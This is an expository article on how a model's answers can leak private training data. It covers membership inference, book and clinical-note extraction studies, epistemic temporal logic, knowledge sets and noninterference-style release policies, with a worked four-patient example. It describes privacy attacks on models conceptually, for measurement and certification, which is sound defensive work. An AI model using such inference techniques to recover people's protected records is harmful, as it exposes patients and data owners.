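# Measuring what a user learns about private training data from a sequence of model answers

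## What a model's answers can reveal about the records it was trained on

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. A developer collects a dataset, such as patient records, documents or labelled photographs, and runs a training procedure on it. The procedure starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, and changes them step by step so that the model's output fits the examples better. The developer then deploys the weights without the dataset. When someone sends the model a query, it uses the weights to compute an answer, which may be a label, a score or a passage of text.

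A model's answer can carry information about a training record that the person asking has never seen. If one record had been different, training would probably have produced slightly different weights, which can give a different answer to the same query. The extreme case is memorization, which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, define as the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, often with the further condition that someone can extract the data nearly word for word. They recovered almost the whole text of two copyrighted books from one 2025 commercial model, though most of their attempts on eleven such books yielded a tenth of the text or less. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model further on 378,000 clinical notes and found that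 the details on an ordinary appointment reminder were enough to extract diagnoses such as HIV.

In symbols, training turns a dataset D into weights W, and the deployed model turns W and a query q into an answer a:

D → W, then (W, q) → a.

Training usually visits the examples in random order, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random. An observer is anyone who sends queries and sees the answers, whether a paying customer or an attacker. A protected record is a training example whose content or presence the observer should not learn, beyond what someone has decided to permit. After n queries the observer holds a list (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ), called the trace, and may have chosen each query based on the answers before it. The training data D stays the same throughout, so each answer can add to what the observer knows about the same records, and the sequence needs to be studied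 as a whole.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, describe the same setting as a pipeline and attach a policy to each part. The training data, the query and the output each carry a label, for instance a list of the users who may see them, and the output's label must be compatible with the labels of all the inputs. Many real systems keep no such labels. As they point out, developers typically ignore ownership and access rights during training and then serve all users from a single model, so a user with no right to open a document may still query a model trained on it.

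### Presence, content and general facts

An observer might learn from a model's answers that a particular record was in its training data. Trying to find this out is known as membership inference, and it can do harm without revealing any of the record's text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone is in the dataset reveals that they have the disease.

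An attacker may already know that a person's record is in the training data and want to learn what it contains. For example, an employer may know that an employee attends a certain clinic and want to know why. NIST uses the term "data reconstruction" for recovering an individual's data, and "attribute inference" for trying to learn a sensitive detail about a person when the attacker already has some of their other details.

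A model can also learn general facts about the population, such as that a cough with weight loss can point to tuberculosis. Learning these is usually the purpose of training, and a model can reveal them without disclosing anything about an individual. But an observer who sees only the answers may be unable to tell a general fact from a disclosed record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two 36-year-old patients. One has weight loss and a cough, so a good model should suggest tuberculosis. The other has high blood pressure and a sore knee. If the model suggests tuberculosis for the second patient because that person's record in the training data mentioned it, the model has disclosed the record, even though its answer is the same as for the first.

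A correct guess about a patient is weak evidence of a leak unless we know what the model would have answered without that patient's record. Ronaghi and colleagues tested a version of this comparison. For each diagnosis, they assembled four groups of 100 patients, with and without the diagnosis, and with and without notes in the training data, and matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They then measured how well the model's output separated patients who had the diagnosis from those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the prompt held only public details such as age, marital status and occupation, the model did no better for patients in the training data than for the others, so its correct guesses came from population patterns. When the prompt held a name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice, the score was on average 0.22 higher for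 patients whose notes were in the training data. The researchers had left names in the notes and had picked only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems, but the same comparison can be used to test them.

Some facts that sound general are specific to the dataset, such as the share of its records with a sensitive attribute, and the data's owner may want to keep those confidential too. NIST classifies attempts to learn them as property inference. A model can also repeat training text without exposing anyone. In the appointment-reminder test of Ronaghi and colleagues, 36% of the copied text was the kind of template wording that clinics paste into many notes. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) even counts accurate recall of clinical guidelines as a benefit. Counting copied words is therefore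 a poor way to measure what someone learned and about whom.

### What the observer sees, what follows, and what the policy permits

Computer security researchers worked on this problem before it arose for language models. Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic (2011), in *Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security*, studied small programs that start from secret values and print public outputs. They distinguish the outputs an attacker has observed, the knowledge those outputs reveal, and the knowledge a policy allows. Any claim about what a model's answers reveal needs to specify the same three things, and people who disagree about whether a model "leaks" often have different versions of them in mind.

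In the framework of Balliu and colleagues, an observer may see anything from every internal step of the computation to only the latest output, with no memory of earlier ones. For trained models, the most important distinction is whether the observer sees the weights or only the answers. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) starts from the observation that companies increasingly run models as services that return predictions and keep the weights private. Wutschitz and colleagues assume a much stronger adversary, who has the weights and also controls part of the training data. A guarantee against someone who has the weights also covers someone who only sends queries, provided that the answers depend on the dataset only through the weights, because anyone with the weights can compute the answers. A guarantee proved only for query access does not cover someone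 who has the weights, so it no longer holds if the model file is published.

What an observer can infer from the trace depends on what they knew beforehand. The usual, cautious assumption is that they know the training method and all public information, but not the protected records. An inference counts if a perfect reasoner could make it, even if no real user would. A dataset remains possible if it could have produced exactly the answers in the trace. If only one dataset could have produced an answer, that answer reveals the protected records completely, even if working them out would take a century.

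The policy is the part people most often leave unstated. A hospital might be willing to reveal what share of its patients have diabetes, but not whether a given patient has it. A publisher might allow a summary of a book but object to a chapter. The strictest policy, which the security literature calls noninterference, permits protected data to have no visible effect, but most useful models need a looser one. Without a policy, it is possible to measure how much information the answers reveal, but not to tell whether that is too much.

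### A proof that leakage is small, and an attack that failed

One successful attack is enough to show that a model leaks, but showing that it leaks little requires ruling out every attack the assumptions allow, including those nobody has invented. A failed attack shows only that one procedure, with a certain budget and certain queries, did not work on one model.

Membership inference attacks that used little computation had often done no better than chance on language models, and it was unclear whether the models revealed little about their training data or the attacks were poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run an attack that required much more computation, and it did clearly better than chance. Its success was still modest under ordinary training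 conditions, but it showed that the earlier failures were at least partly due to weak attacks.

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) prompted a model of hospital records with short stretches of patients' histories. The model disclosed depression no more often for patients in its training data than for others. They caution that this "does not exclude memorisation", because the prompts were short and the diagnosis often came later in the history than the model's output reached. In a second test, they gave each of 228,508 patients a random label, A or B, trained a model on histories with the label at the end, and checked whether the model gave the right label the higher probability. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model predict them. Recovery was slightly above chance for the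 training patients, at 0.549 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and at chance for everyone else. The same test recovered nearly every label from a model that the researchers had deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients. This control shows that the test could have detected strong memorization if there had been any, but it does not rule out that a better test would find more.

A proof can limit how well any attack works under stated assumptions, without anyone having to test attacks one by one. Zhu and colleagues consider a pool of examples, each with an even chance of going into the training set, so an observer who guesses whether a given example went in will be right half the time. They add carefully chosen noise to every answer and prove that after a million queries no observer can be right more than 51.08% of the time, regardless of computing power or how cleverly each query builds on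 earlier answers. The proof assumes, among other things, that the training set was drawn at random in this way and that the observer learns about it only through the answers, so the limit doesn't apply if, for example, an employee leaks the training data.

A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that some leakage condition holds. It gives an upper bound on what an observer can learn, while an attack gives a lower bound, and the two may be far apart. Differential privacy, for example, is a widely used bound on how much one record can change the probability of any output. NIST notes that the mathematical analysis behind it is often worst-case and not tight, and therefore recommends attacks as a complement to the proof. A model can leak little despite a high upper bound, or be unsafe despite a low lower bound. Whether a certificate can cover a whole sequence of queries is a hard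 question when the observer picks each query after seeing the last answer.

### Four patients and three queries

A reader can follow such a sequence by hand in a very small case. Four patients, numbered 1 to 4, appear on a public chart that plots, for example, age against blood pressure. Everyone knows each patient's identity and position on the chart. Each patient also has a secret label, 1 for yes or 0 for no, which might record the result of a medical test. Before any query, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 datasets are possible, one for each combination of labels. The true labels, in order, are 1, 0, 1, 0.

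A query is a point on the chart. The model finds the three patients nearest to that point and returns the label that at least two of them share. Training consists of storing the four records, which serve the same role as weights in a larger model, and nothing is random. The observer knows the rule and the chart, so can tell in advance which three patients the model will use for any query.

| Query | Three nearest patients (public) | Their labels (secret) | Answer (visible to the observer) |
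|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |

In this example, everyone knows that all four patients are in the dataset, and the protected part of each record is its label. The number of 1s among the four labels is a fact about the dataset as a whole. A policy could let an observer learn this number but nothing more about any particular patient.

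The example also shows why proof is easy on a small scale and hard on a large one. Three queries to each of 16 datasets give 48 answers, few enough to write out by hand and check a claim about every case. The random labels of Stibbe and colleagues pose the same kind of puzzle, with one secret binary label per patient, but the number of ways to assign 228,508 labels has nearly 69,000 digits. No computer could check them all, so a proof about a model of that size needs a method that doesn't list every case.

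## How epistemic temporal logic describes what an observer knows after each answer

In the four-patient example, the observer starts with 16 possible datasets and crosses some off after each answer. Epistemic temporal logic is a formal language for describing this kind of process. Its formulas can refer to what someone knows (the "epistemic" part) and to what is true now, later or always (the "temporal" part). An analyst can write a claim such as "the observer will never learn from these answers whether patient 1 tested positive" as a formula, then try to prove or refute it.

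### Executions, points and traces

Balliu and colleagues use the logic to study programs in a very small language with assignments, conditions, loops and a command out(e), which shows the observer the value of an expression e. All the secrets are in the program's variables before it starts. An execution is the sequence of states a program goes through from a particular starting state, and a point (π, i) is the place execution π has reached after i steps.

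The trace at a point lists all the outputs so far. This observer sees nothing else, and so cannot tell apart two points with the same trace, even if the variables have different values there. Balliu and colleagues call the set of all points with a given trace τ its epoch:

epoch(τ) = {(π, i) : trace(π, i) = τ}.

Here π ranges over every possible execution of the program, from every possible starting state, not just the actual one.

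If the observer chooses queries A, B and C in advance, the four-patient model is a program of this kind. Its variables x₁ to x₄ hold the secret labels, and it runs three out commands, each outputting the majority label among three patients. Each of the 16 datasets gives one execution. Before the first answer, the trace is empty, and all 16 executions have a point in its epoch. After query A returns 1, only eight executions have a point in the new trace's epoch.

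An epoch is a set of points, but the observer mainly wants to know about the data. Replacing each point with the dataset from which its execution started gives the knowledge set, which contains every dataset that could have produced the trace. Askarov and Sabelfeld (2007) had already described an attacker's knowledge in this way in *Gradual Release*. In one of their examples, a program adds two secret numbers and the attacker sees that the sum is 10, so the knowledge set contains (1, 9), (2, 8), (3, 7) and every other pair with that sum. Askarov and Sabelfeld explain that what the attacker knows is that everything outside the set is impossible. A large knowledge set therefore means that the observer knows little.

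### Known, possible, always and until

The simplest formulas, such as x₃ = 1, compare values. "And" and "not" combine formulas, and the four operators in the table below express knowledge and time. φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the examples are all true when the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Operator | When it is true at a point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kφ (known) | φ is true at every point with the same trace | After A and B: K(x₃ = 1) |
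| Lφ (still possible) | φ is true at one or more points with the same trace | After A and B: L(x₁ = 1), and also L(x₁ = 0) |
| Gφ (always) | φ is true now and at every later point of this execution | After A and B: G K(x₃ = 1) |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later in this execution, and φ is true at every point before that | At the start: L(x₁ = 0) U K(x₁ = 1) |

K and L look across executions, at everything else that could have produced the same trace. G and U look forward along a single execution. The two kinds are most useful in combination. For example, the formula

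G(L(x₁ = 0) ∧ L(x₁ = 1))

means that both labels for patient 1 remain possible forever, so the observer never finds out which is right. With the labels 1, 0, 1, 0 the formula is false at the start, because query C will settle the matter. With the labels 0, 0, 0, 0 it is true, because three answers of 0 leave open that patient 1 is the only positive one. A program satisfies a formula only if the formula is true at the start of every execution, so this model does not satisfy it. One unlucky dataset is enough to fail the test.

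Lφ is an abbreviation for "the observer does not know that φ is false". L is the most important operator for privacy because keeping a label secret means keeping the alternatives possible. Balliu and colleagues write all their security conditions with L, without using K directly.

The logic also includes formulas about a variable's initial value, even if the program has since overwritten it. This is useful here because a developer may delete the training data as soon as training ends, but the observer will still want to learn what it contained.

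### Interpreted systems and perfect recall

This way of defining knowledge comes from research on distributed systems, in which several computers work together by exchanging messages. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses proposed viewing communication as changing a system's state of knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) is the standard source for the general models, called interpreted systems.

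In an interpreted system, each agent has a local state containing all the information it can access. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true at every point where its local state is the same. Balliu and colleagues show that their logic fits this pattern, with the observer as the only agent and the trace as its local state.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this an "external, information-based notion" of knowledge. What an agent knows depends on the information it has, whether or not it has thought that information through. Whatever an agent knows in this sense is true, because the actual state is always among the points the agent considers possible. An observer who confidently but wrongly concludes that patient 2 tested positive therefore does not know this, though the mistake might still harm the patient.

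An agent's local state need not include its past. An agent has perfect recall if its current local state determines the whole sequence of local states it has gone through, ignoring immediate repetitions. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2008) defines this formally and remarks that almost all models in the security literature assume perfect recall, usually without saying so. An agent whose local state is a trace of every output has perfect recall.

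Perfect recall explains why a knowledge set never grows. An execution that has produced the answers 1, 0 must first have produced the answer 1, so any dataset that is possible after the second answer was already possible after the first. Askarov and Sabelfeld call this the monotonicity of knowledge. It would fail for an observer who remembered only the latest answer. Perfect recall is a realistic assumption, though, because anyone can save a model's answers in a file.

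Several people can also pool the answers they receive. Balliu's *A Logic for Information Flow Analysis of Distributed Programs*, a later extension of the logic, treats colluding observers as one observer who sees everything that any of them sees. Suppose three people each send the four-patient model one of the three queries. Each is left with eight possible datasets and knows nobody's label, but together they can work out all four. If one person can open many accounts, or customers can share answers, a separate guarantee for each account does not protect the patients.

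### From 16 datasets to one

The table below shows the knowledge set after each of the three answers. Each dataset is written as its four labels in order, so the true dataset is 1010.

| Answers so far | Datasets still possible | Number | What the observer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 16 | Nothing about the labels |
| A = 1 | 0110, 0111, 1010, 1011, 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 8 | At least two of patients 1, 2 and 3 are positive |
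| A = 1, B = 0 | 0110, 1010 | 2 | Patient 3 is positive, patient 4 is negative, and exactly one of patients 1 and 2 is positive |
| A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 | 1010 | 1 | Every label |

The first answer halves the set without disclosing any single label, since every patient is positive in some of the remaining datasets and negative in others. The second answer discloses the labels of patients 3 and 4. B = 0 means that at most one of patients 1, 2 and 4 is positive, so patients 1 and 2 cannot both be positive. A = 1 requires at least two positives among patients 1, 2 and 3, so patient 3 must be positive, along with either patient 1 or patient 2. B = 0 allows no further positives, so patient 4 is negative. The answer to B therefore discloses patient 3's label even though it does not depend on that label.

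A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Going from 16 datasets to one takes four halvings, so the observer has gained 4 bits from three yes-or-no answers. This is possible because an unexpected answer rules out more datasets than an expected one. After A = 1, six of the eight remaining datasets would have given 1 for query B, and two would have given 0. The observer got 0, which ruled out three quarters of the remaining datasets and so provided 2 bits.

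Three yes-or-no answers give at most 3 bits on average over all the datasets. They can form at most eight different traces, so they sort the 16 datasets into at most eight groups, and the observer learns only which group contains the actual dataset. If every group held two datasets, the gain would always be exactly 3 bits. The average is lower when the groups are unequal, because most datasets are then in the larger groups, where the observer learns less.

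The groups in this example differ in size. Each of the six datasets with two positive and two negative patients has its own trace, so the observer identifies it completely and gains 4 bits. The five datasets with at most one positive patient all give the answers 0, 0, 0, and the five with at least three all give 1, 1, 1. In these ten cases, five datasets remain possible and the observer gains only about 1.7 bits. The average gain over all 16 datasets is about 2.55 bits. A guarantee about the average would therefore do little to protect the patients in the example, because their labels form one of the six datasets that the answers reveal completely.

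The same kind of counting gives a limit for larger models. Stibbe and colleagues trained a model on 228,508 patients with random binary labels. If each answer were a 32-bit number, an observer would need at least 7,141 answers to be sure of recovering all the labels, because fewer answers could not form a different trace for every possible set of labels. This limit does not protect an individual patient, whose label is one bit and could be disclosed by the first answer.

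### The deployed model as a program

For a real model, the initial state consists of the training data and a random seed, a number from which a computer generates all its random choices in training and in answering. The data, the seed and the queries together determine everything else. The outputs are the model's answers. Training is a very long series of steps with no output, so the observer's trace stays empty throughout.

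The observer normally does not know the seed, so a dataset stays in the knowledge set as long as at least one seed could have led from it to the answers in the trace. This can make the set look reassuringly large. A language model that picks words at random might produce almost any text after training on almost any dataset, so an answer may rule out no datasets while making some far more probable than others. This logic cannot measure that change because it does not include probabilities.

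Queries are a bigger problem, because programs in the 2011 language cannot receive input once they have started. The example avoided this by fixing A, B and C beforehand. A real observer would see from the first two answers that only 0110 and 1010 remain, and then choose a query that gives different answers for those two, such as C. Repeating A would add no information.

*Assuming You Know* (Chudnov and Naumann, 2018) models programs that wait for an input, run a piece of code called a handler, possibly produce some outputs, and then wait for the next input. Inputs and outputs travel on channels, and each observer has access to only some of them. All variables start at zero, so even secrets have to arrive as inputs. One example is a survey program that protects its respondents by sometimes replacing a true response with a random one. The responses arrive on a private channel and the random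 bits on another. A deployed model fits the same scheme if the training records arrive on a private channel, the random bits on a second channel, and the queries on a public one.

The knowledge set now consists of whole input histories consistent with everything the observer has sent and seen. Taking the training records from each history gives a set of possible datasets, as before. Only the answer to a query, not the act of sending it, can shrink that set. As Chudnov and Naumann put it, the observer learns nothing from their own input, because they chose it themselves.

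A certificate covers queries that an observer chooses along the way if it proves that some condition holds after every possible trace, for all lists of queries. The observer's choice of the next query can depend only on the trace so far and on what they already knew. Their strategy therefore affects which of the possible traces occurs, but it cannot produce a trace outside that collection. The definition needs no special treatment of adaptive observers, though the number of traces that the proof has to cover may be enormous.

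These definitions are easy to get wrong. The main proof in the 2018 paper had a flaw, which its authors announced when they presented it. Naumann (2026), in *Assuming You Knew*, corrected the theory and checked it with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. During this work, the AI coding assistant Claude Code found a counterexample to the claim that a visible output can never enlarge the knowledge set. The 2018 definition admitted only histories whose visible events were exactly those seen so far, so a hidden input that could arrive only after the latest answer would join the set as a new possibility. Naumann's definition admits every history whose visible events begin with those seen so far, however it continues, so the set can never grow.

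### An observer with unlimited time and perfect logic

The observer in all these models reasons perfectly, a property called logical omniscience. This includes unlimited computation, because the definition of K depends only on which points share a trace, not on how long it would take to find them. A person can do the reasoning by hand for four patients. For a neural network, the direct method would be to train a new model on every candidate dataset with every possible seed and compare its answers with the trace, which is feasible for at most a tiny fraction of the candidates.

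Assuming such an unrealistic observer strengthens a guarantee. If a perfect reasoner cannot rule out that patient 1 is negative, then no real attacker with the same information can be certain that patient 1 is positive, even if computers become much faster or someone invents a better attack.

The same assumption can greatly overstate the present danger, most clearly when a program uses encryption. Askarov and Sabelfeld consider a program that encrypts a secret and publishes the result. By the basic definition, the program would disclose everything, because the published text would narrow the knowledge set to the exact key and the exact secret, although no real attacker could work them out. Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore changed the definition so that the observer cannot distinguish between encryptions of different secrets until the program releases the key, at which point the knowledge set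 shrinks.

A model that returns detailed scores raises a similar difficulty. Changing one training record may alter a score only in its last few digits. If all 16 datasets in the small example produced slightly different scores, one answer would narrow the knowledge set to a single dataset. The measure would be the same whether an observer could easily work out the labels from the score or could not recover them in practice.

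Another remedy is to replace the perfect reasoner with a particular algorithm. In *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, Halpern and Pucella use "algorithmic knowledge", which means that the attacker knows only what a specified algorithm can compute. An attacker who cannot factor large numbers therefore does not know their factors. The algorithm does not have to be reliable. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* points out that an algorithm that answers yes to both a statement and its negation may still be a fair description of how a limited agent works.

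This gives a more realistic measure but a weaker guarantee, because a proof about one algorithm does not cover one invented later. It is also hard to say what an attacker cannot compute about a trained model, because training, unlike encryption, is not designed to be hard to reverse. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete books from a commercial model, so attackers can make at least some inferences that might have seemed out of reach.

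### What the observer knows beforehand, and what the trace leaves out

The observer also knows the program. Chudnov and Naumann call the adversary "omniscient about the program and its semantics", which for a deployed model would include the training method and every setting the developer chose. Outsiders rarely know all of this. An observer who is unsure which of two training methods the developer used can't rule out any dataset that could have produced the observed answers under either method, so their knowledge set is at least as large as that of someone who knows the method. The assumption therefore makes the measure too pessimistic for most outsiders, but the guarantee still holds if an employee publishes the training code.

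Other simplifications weaken the guarantee. A proof covers only observers who start out knowing no more than the analyst assumed. The calculation for the four patients began with all 16 datasets, as if the observer had no private information. If the observer has heard that exactly one of patients 1 and 2 tested positive, they know what those two labels contribute to query A, so the answer reveals patient 3's label. An analysis that started from all 16 datasets would have concluded that one query discloses nobody's label, which is correct for an observer without this information but not for this one.

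The trace may also omit things that a real observer can see. Balliu and colleagues ignore the lower-level effects of compilers and run-time systems, and their observer has no clock. In Balliu's later version of the logic, the analyst can set how precisely the observer knows the time. If a deployed model took slightly longer to answer questions about patients in its training data, an observer who timed the answers could identify those patients, even if the text revealed nothing. Error messages and refusals could also identify them. The guarantee covers timing, error messages and refusals only if the analyst includes them in the trace.

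## Noninterference and policies that permit some release

A security condition compares an observer's knowledge set with what the observer is allowed to work out. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined noninterference, the strictest such condition.

They described a computer system as a machine that several users share. Users issue commands, which change the machine's state, and each user sees outputs that depend on the state. A group of users G does not interfere with another user u if nothing G does affects what u sees. To make this exact, take any sequence of commands w and delete every command that came from G. If p(w) is the shorter sequence that remains, noninterference requires that for every w

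output to u after w = output to u after p(w).

For a deployed model, G could be the hospital staff who upload patient records, and u could be a customer who sends queries. Noninterference would then require that the customer get exactly the same answers as if the staff had never uploaded anything.

### Two runs, or one observer

The programs that Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic studied take no commands once they have started, so there is nothing to delete. Balliu and colleagues instead compare runs that start from different secrets. They divide the initial values into public and secret ones, and require that for any two executions π₁ and π₂ with the same public initial values

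trace(π₁) = trace(π₂).

Showing a violation takes two runs. The four-patient model answers 1, 0, 1 when the labels are 1010 and 0, 0, 0 when they are 0000, so it violates the condition.

A second definition, absence of knowledge, refers to the observer instead. It requires that at every point of every execution, every possible combination of secret values is still possible. In the notation of epistemic temporal logic, with the public values held fixed, this is

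G(L(D = d₁) ∧ L(D = d₂) ∧ …),

where D is the initial dataset and the formula has one L for each dataset it might have been. For the four patients there are 16 of these terms, and the knowledge set must keep all 16 datasets forever.

The definition has to cover combinations of secrets because an answer can rule out some combinations without revealing any single secret. One of the programs that Balliu and colleagues consider has two secret bits and outputs whether they differ. Either bit could still be true or false after the output, but two of the four combinations are ruled out, so the program fails the definition. Query A in the four-patient example also fails, because it rules out eight datasets even though it discloses nobody's label.

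Balliu and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. In one direction, suppose that all datasets produce the same trace. At any point, the observer has seen the trace up to that point, and a run on any other dataset would have produced the same part. The observer therefore can't rule out any dataset.

Conversely, suppose the observer can never rule out a dataset. Let D and D′ be two datasets, and let the run on D end with the trace τ. D′ is still possible at that point. Because the program is deterministic, D′ has only one run, so the full trace of that run must begin with τ. Swapping D and D′ shows that the trace of D also begins with the full trace of D′, so the two traces are identical. If a run never ends, the same argument works for every finite prefix of its trace.

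The argument fails for a model that picks its words at random. Such a model can give different answers on the same dataset, so a difference between two runs does not show that the data had any effect. Neither definition accounts for probabilities.

### Why strict noninterference rejects useful models

Under noninterference, the answers do not depend on the protected records, so no answer ever rules out a possible dataset. An observer can send a million queries, in any order, and learn nothing about those records. But a model that satisfied this condition for the four patients would have to answer query A the same way whether all of them or none of them had tested positive, so there would be no point in training it on their labels.

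A weaker requirement may seem more promising: changing any one patient's record should change nothing, though the dataset as a whole may still matter. For a deterministic model, this turns out to be the same requirement. It is possible to get from any dataset to any other by changing one label at a time, for example

1010 → 0010 → 0110 → 0100 → 0101.

If changing one record never changes an answer, then the datasets 1010 and 0101 must give the same answers, and so must every other pair. The same argument holds for a million records, provided that every dataset along the way is a possible one. So if a deterministic model's answers depend on protected records, changing one record must change its answer for some dataset and some query. Differential privacy instead allows each one-record change to alter the probabilities of answers slightly. Over thousands of such changes, these slight differences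 can add up, which allows the model to learn from the records.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Required Information Release* (Chong, 2012) lists systems that must disclose some of the information they hold. For example, an auction must announce the winning bid, and a drug company must report its trial results. These required disclosures violate noninterference. A useful model can satisfy noninterference only if its skill comes from data that nobody needs to protect. Wutschitz and colleagues define noninterference for machine-learning pipelines, and a later section examines models built to satisfy it.

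Noninterference correctly accepts some programs that look as if they leak secrets. In one of Chong's examples, a program reads a credit card number and is supposed to reveal the last four digits. It prints every number from 0 to 9,999 in order, and one line of its code prints the card's last four digits when the count reaches them. The observer sees the same list for every card, so they learn nothing about the card number.

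### Releasing one fact and nothing more

Most practical policies permit an observer to learn something. Let φ(D) be a fact about the dataset, such as how many labels are positive. A program satisfies noninterference modulo φ if any two executions with the same public values and the same value of φ produce the same trace. The observer may then learn φ(D), but cannot distinguish between datasets with the same value of φ. If φ has the same value for every dataset, this is equivalent to strict noninterference. A policy can also release several facts, and a program that satisfies the policy will still satisfy it if more facts are added.

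The policy has to release the specific fact that the program reveals, not just the same amount of information. Balliu and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs 1 if a secret number h is zero and 2 otherwise. The program passes if the policy releases whether h is zero. It fails if the policy releases whether h is at least zero, because h = 0 and h = 1 both meet that condition but produce different outputs. Each policy releases the answer to one yes-or-no question, but only the first releases the answer that the program reveals.

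The same condition can be stated in terms of knowledge. Let R be the set of datasets that agree with the true one on all public information and on every fact released so far. These are the datasets that the policy requires to stay possible. Let K be the observer's knowledge set. The program satisfies the policy if

R ⊆ K

for every true dataset and every trace that it can produce. In words, every dataset that the policy requires to stay possible must still be in the observer's knowledge set. Balliu and colleagues call this condition epistemic release. K can shrink with any answer, but R shrinks only when the policy releases something, so a program may pass the test for many answers and then fail.

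### The count policy for four patients

Suppose that the hospital will let observers learn how many of the four patients tested positive, but nothing else. The true labels are 1010, so the count is two. Six datasets have exactly two positive labels, and the policy requires all of them to stay possible:

R = {0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100}.

After query A returns 1, the knowledge set K contains eight datasets, which is more than six, but it excludes 0011, 0101 and 1001. In each of these, only one of patients 1, 2 and 3 is positive, so the model would have answered 0. R therefore does not lie inside K, so the first answer already breaks the policy.

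The harm becomes clear if the observer also learns the count, as the policy allows. The only datasets with two positive labels that give the answer 1 are 0110, 1010 and 1100, and patient 4 is negative in all three. The observer has therefore learned patient 4's label from a permitted fact and an answer that doesn't depend on patient 4.

The table compares four models that could answer query A when the labels are 1010.

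| What the model returns | Answer | Datasets still possible | Do they include all six in R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label of the three nearest patients | 1 | 8 | No |
| 1, whatever the labels are | 1 | 16 | Yes |
| 1 if at least two of the four patients are positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 11 | Yes |
| The number of positive patients | 2 | 6 | Yes |

The last model leaves the observer with the fewest candidate datasets yet satisfies the policy, while the first leaves more and violates it. A limit on the size of the knowledge set, or on the number of bits an observer gains, would wrongly favor the first model over the last.

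A deterministic model that uses only the count passes for any sequence of queries, including queries that the observer chooses based on earlier answers. Two datasets with the same count give the same answer to the first query, so an observer following a fixed strategy sends the same second query in both cases, gets the same answer again, and so on. However, the model doesn't use a patient's position on the chart, so it cannot distinguish a patient at high risk from one at low risk.

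The original model breaks the policy only when exactly two patients are positive. Among the other ten datasets, its answers don't distinguish between datasets with the same count. A tester who tried only one of those ten would find no violation, but a certificate has to cover all 16 datasets.

### Where and when a release may happen

A policy can also restrict which part of a program releases a fact. For example, a hospital might approve one piece of code that computes statistics and forbid the rest of the system from revealing anything. Balliu and colleagues represent each fact with a flag that starts false and stays true once the program sets it. R depends only on the facts whose flags are true. A program that outputs two secret bits passes if it sets the flag for each bit before outputting that bit. If it doesn't set the first flag, R still contains both values of the first bit after the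 program outputs that bit, but K contains only one, so the program fails.

Permission to release one fact about a secret does not cover other facts about it. Suppose a program computes a hash of a secret, a scrambled number derived from the secret, and the policy lets it reveal only whether the last 64 bits of the hash match a public number. The program violates the policy if it also outputs the remainder when the hash is divided by 3, even though it was already using the hash for a permitted purpose. Similarly, permission to publish a count of positive labels does not allow a model to use those labels in other answers.

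Policies about time pair a fact with a condition and allow the observer to learn the fact once the condition has held. Balliu and colleagues consider a program that sells data and must keep the data secret until the customer has paid. The program may also reveal the price, but only if it is no higher than a public limit. If the price is over the limit, the program outputs "ok" instead, so the customer learns that the price was over the limit. The policy therefore needs to permit the release of that fact too, from the beginning.

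Statistics offices and hospitals face the same difficulty when they withhold small numbers. Suppose the four-patient model may reveal the count only if it is at least two, and otherwise answers "withheld". That answer leaves five possible datasets, all with at most one positive patient. The policy would have to permit observers to learn whether the count is below two, because otherwise withholding any count would violate it.

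A policy can also depend on how many times someone has asked. Chudnov and Naumann discuss a login system that may reveal whether a guessed password is right, but only for a limited number of guesses. They point out that this is unacceptable if there are few possible passwords. The four labels have only 16 possible combinations, so if all were equally likely, an observer allowed ten different guesses at the whole combination would have a 10 in 16 chance of finding it.

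In all these examples, the set of facts the observer is allowed to learn only grows. Withdrawing permission raises further problems because the observer may already have the answer. A later section covers these problems.

### A corrected theory for systems that take queries

A deployed model receives queries while it runs, so the inclusion test has to allow for inputs. The 2018 framework of Chudnov and Naumann was meant to provide such a test. Programmers mark permitted releases with "assume" statements in the code, and the framework turns these into a set R of input histories that must stay possible. Naumann attributes the flaw in the framework's main proof to the definition of R, which depended on the trace of events the observer had seen. The proof fails in the case where an alternative input history disagrees with one of the "assume" statements.

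The corrected definition takes R from the run itself, including its internal states and the release statements it passed. This matters because two runs can look the same from outside even though only one of them has reached a given release statement. After each new event, the theory then requires

K(new) ⊇ K′(old) ∩ R.

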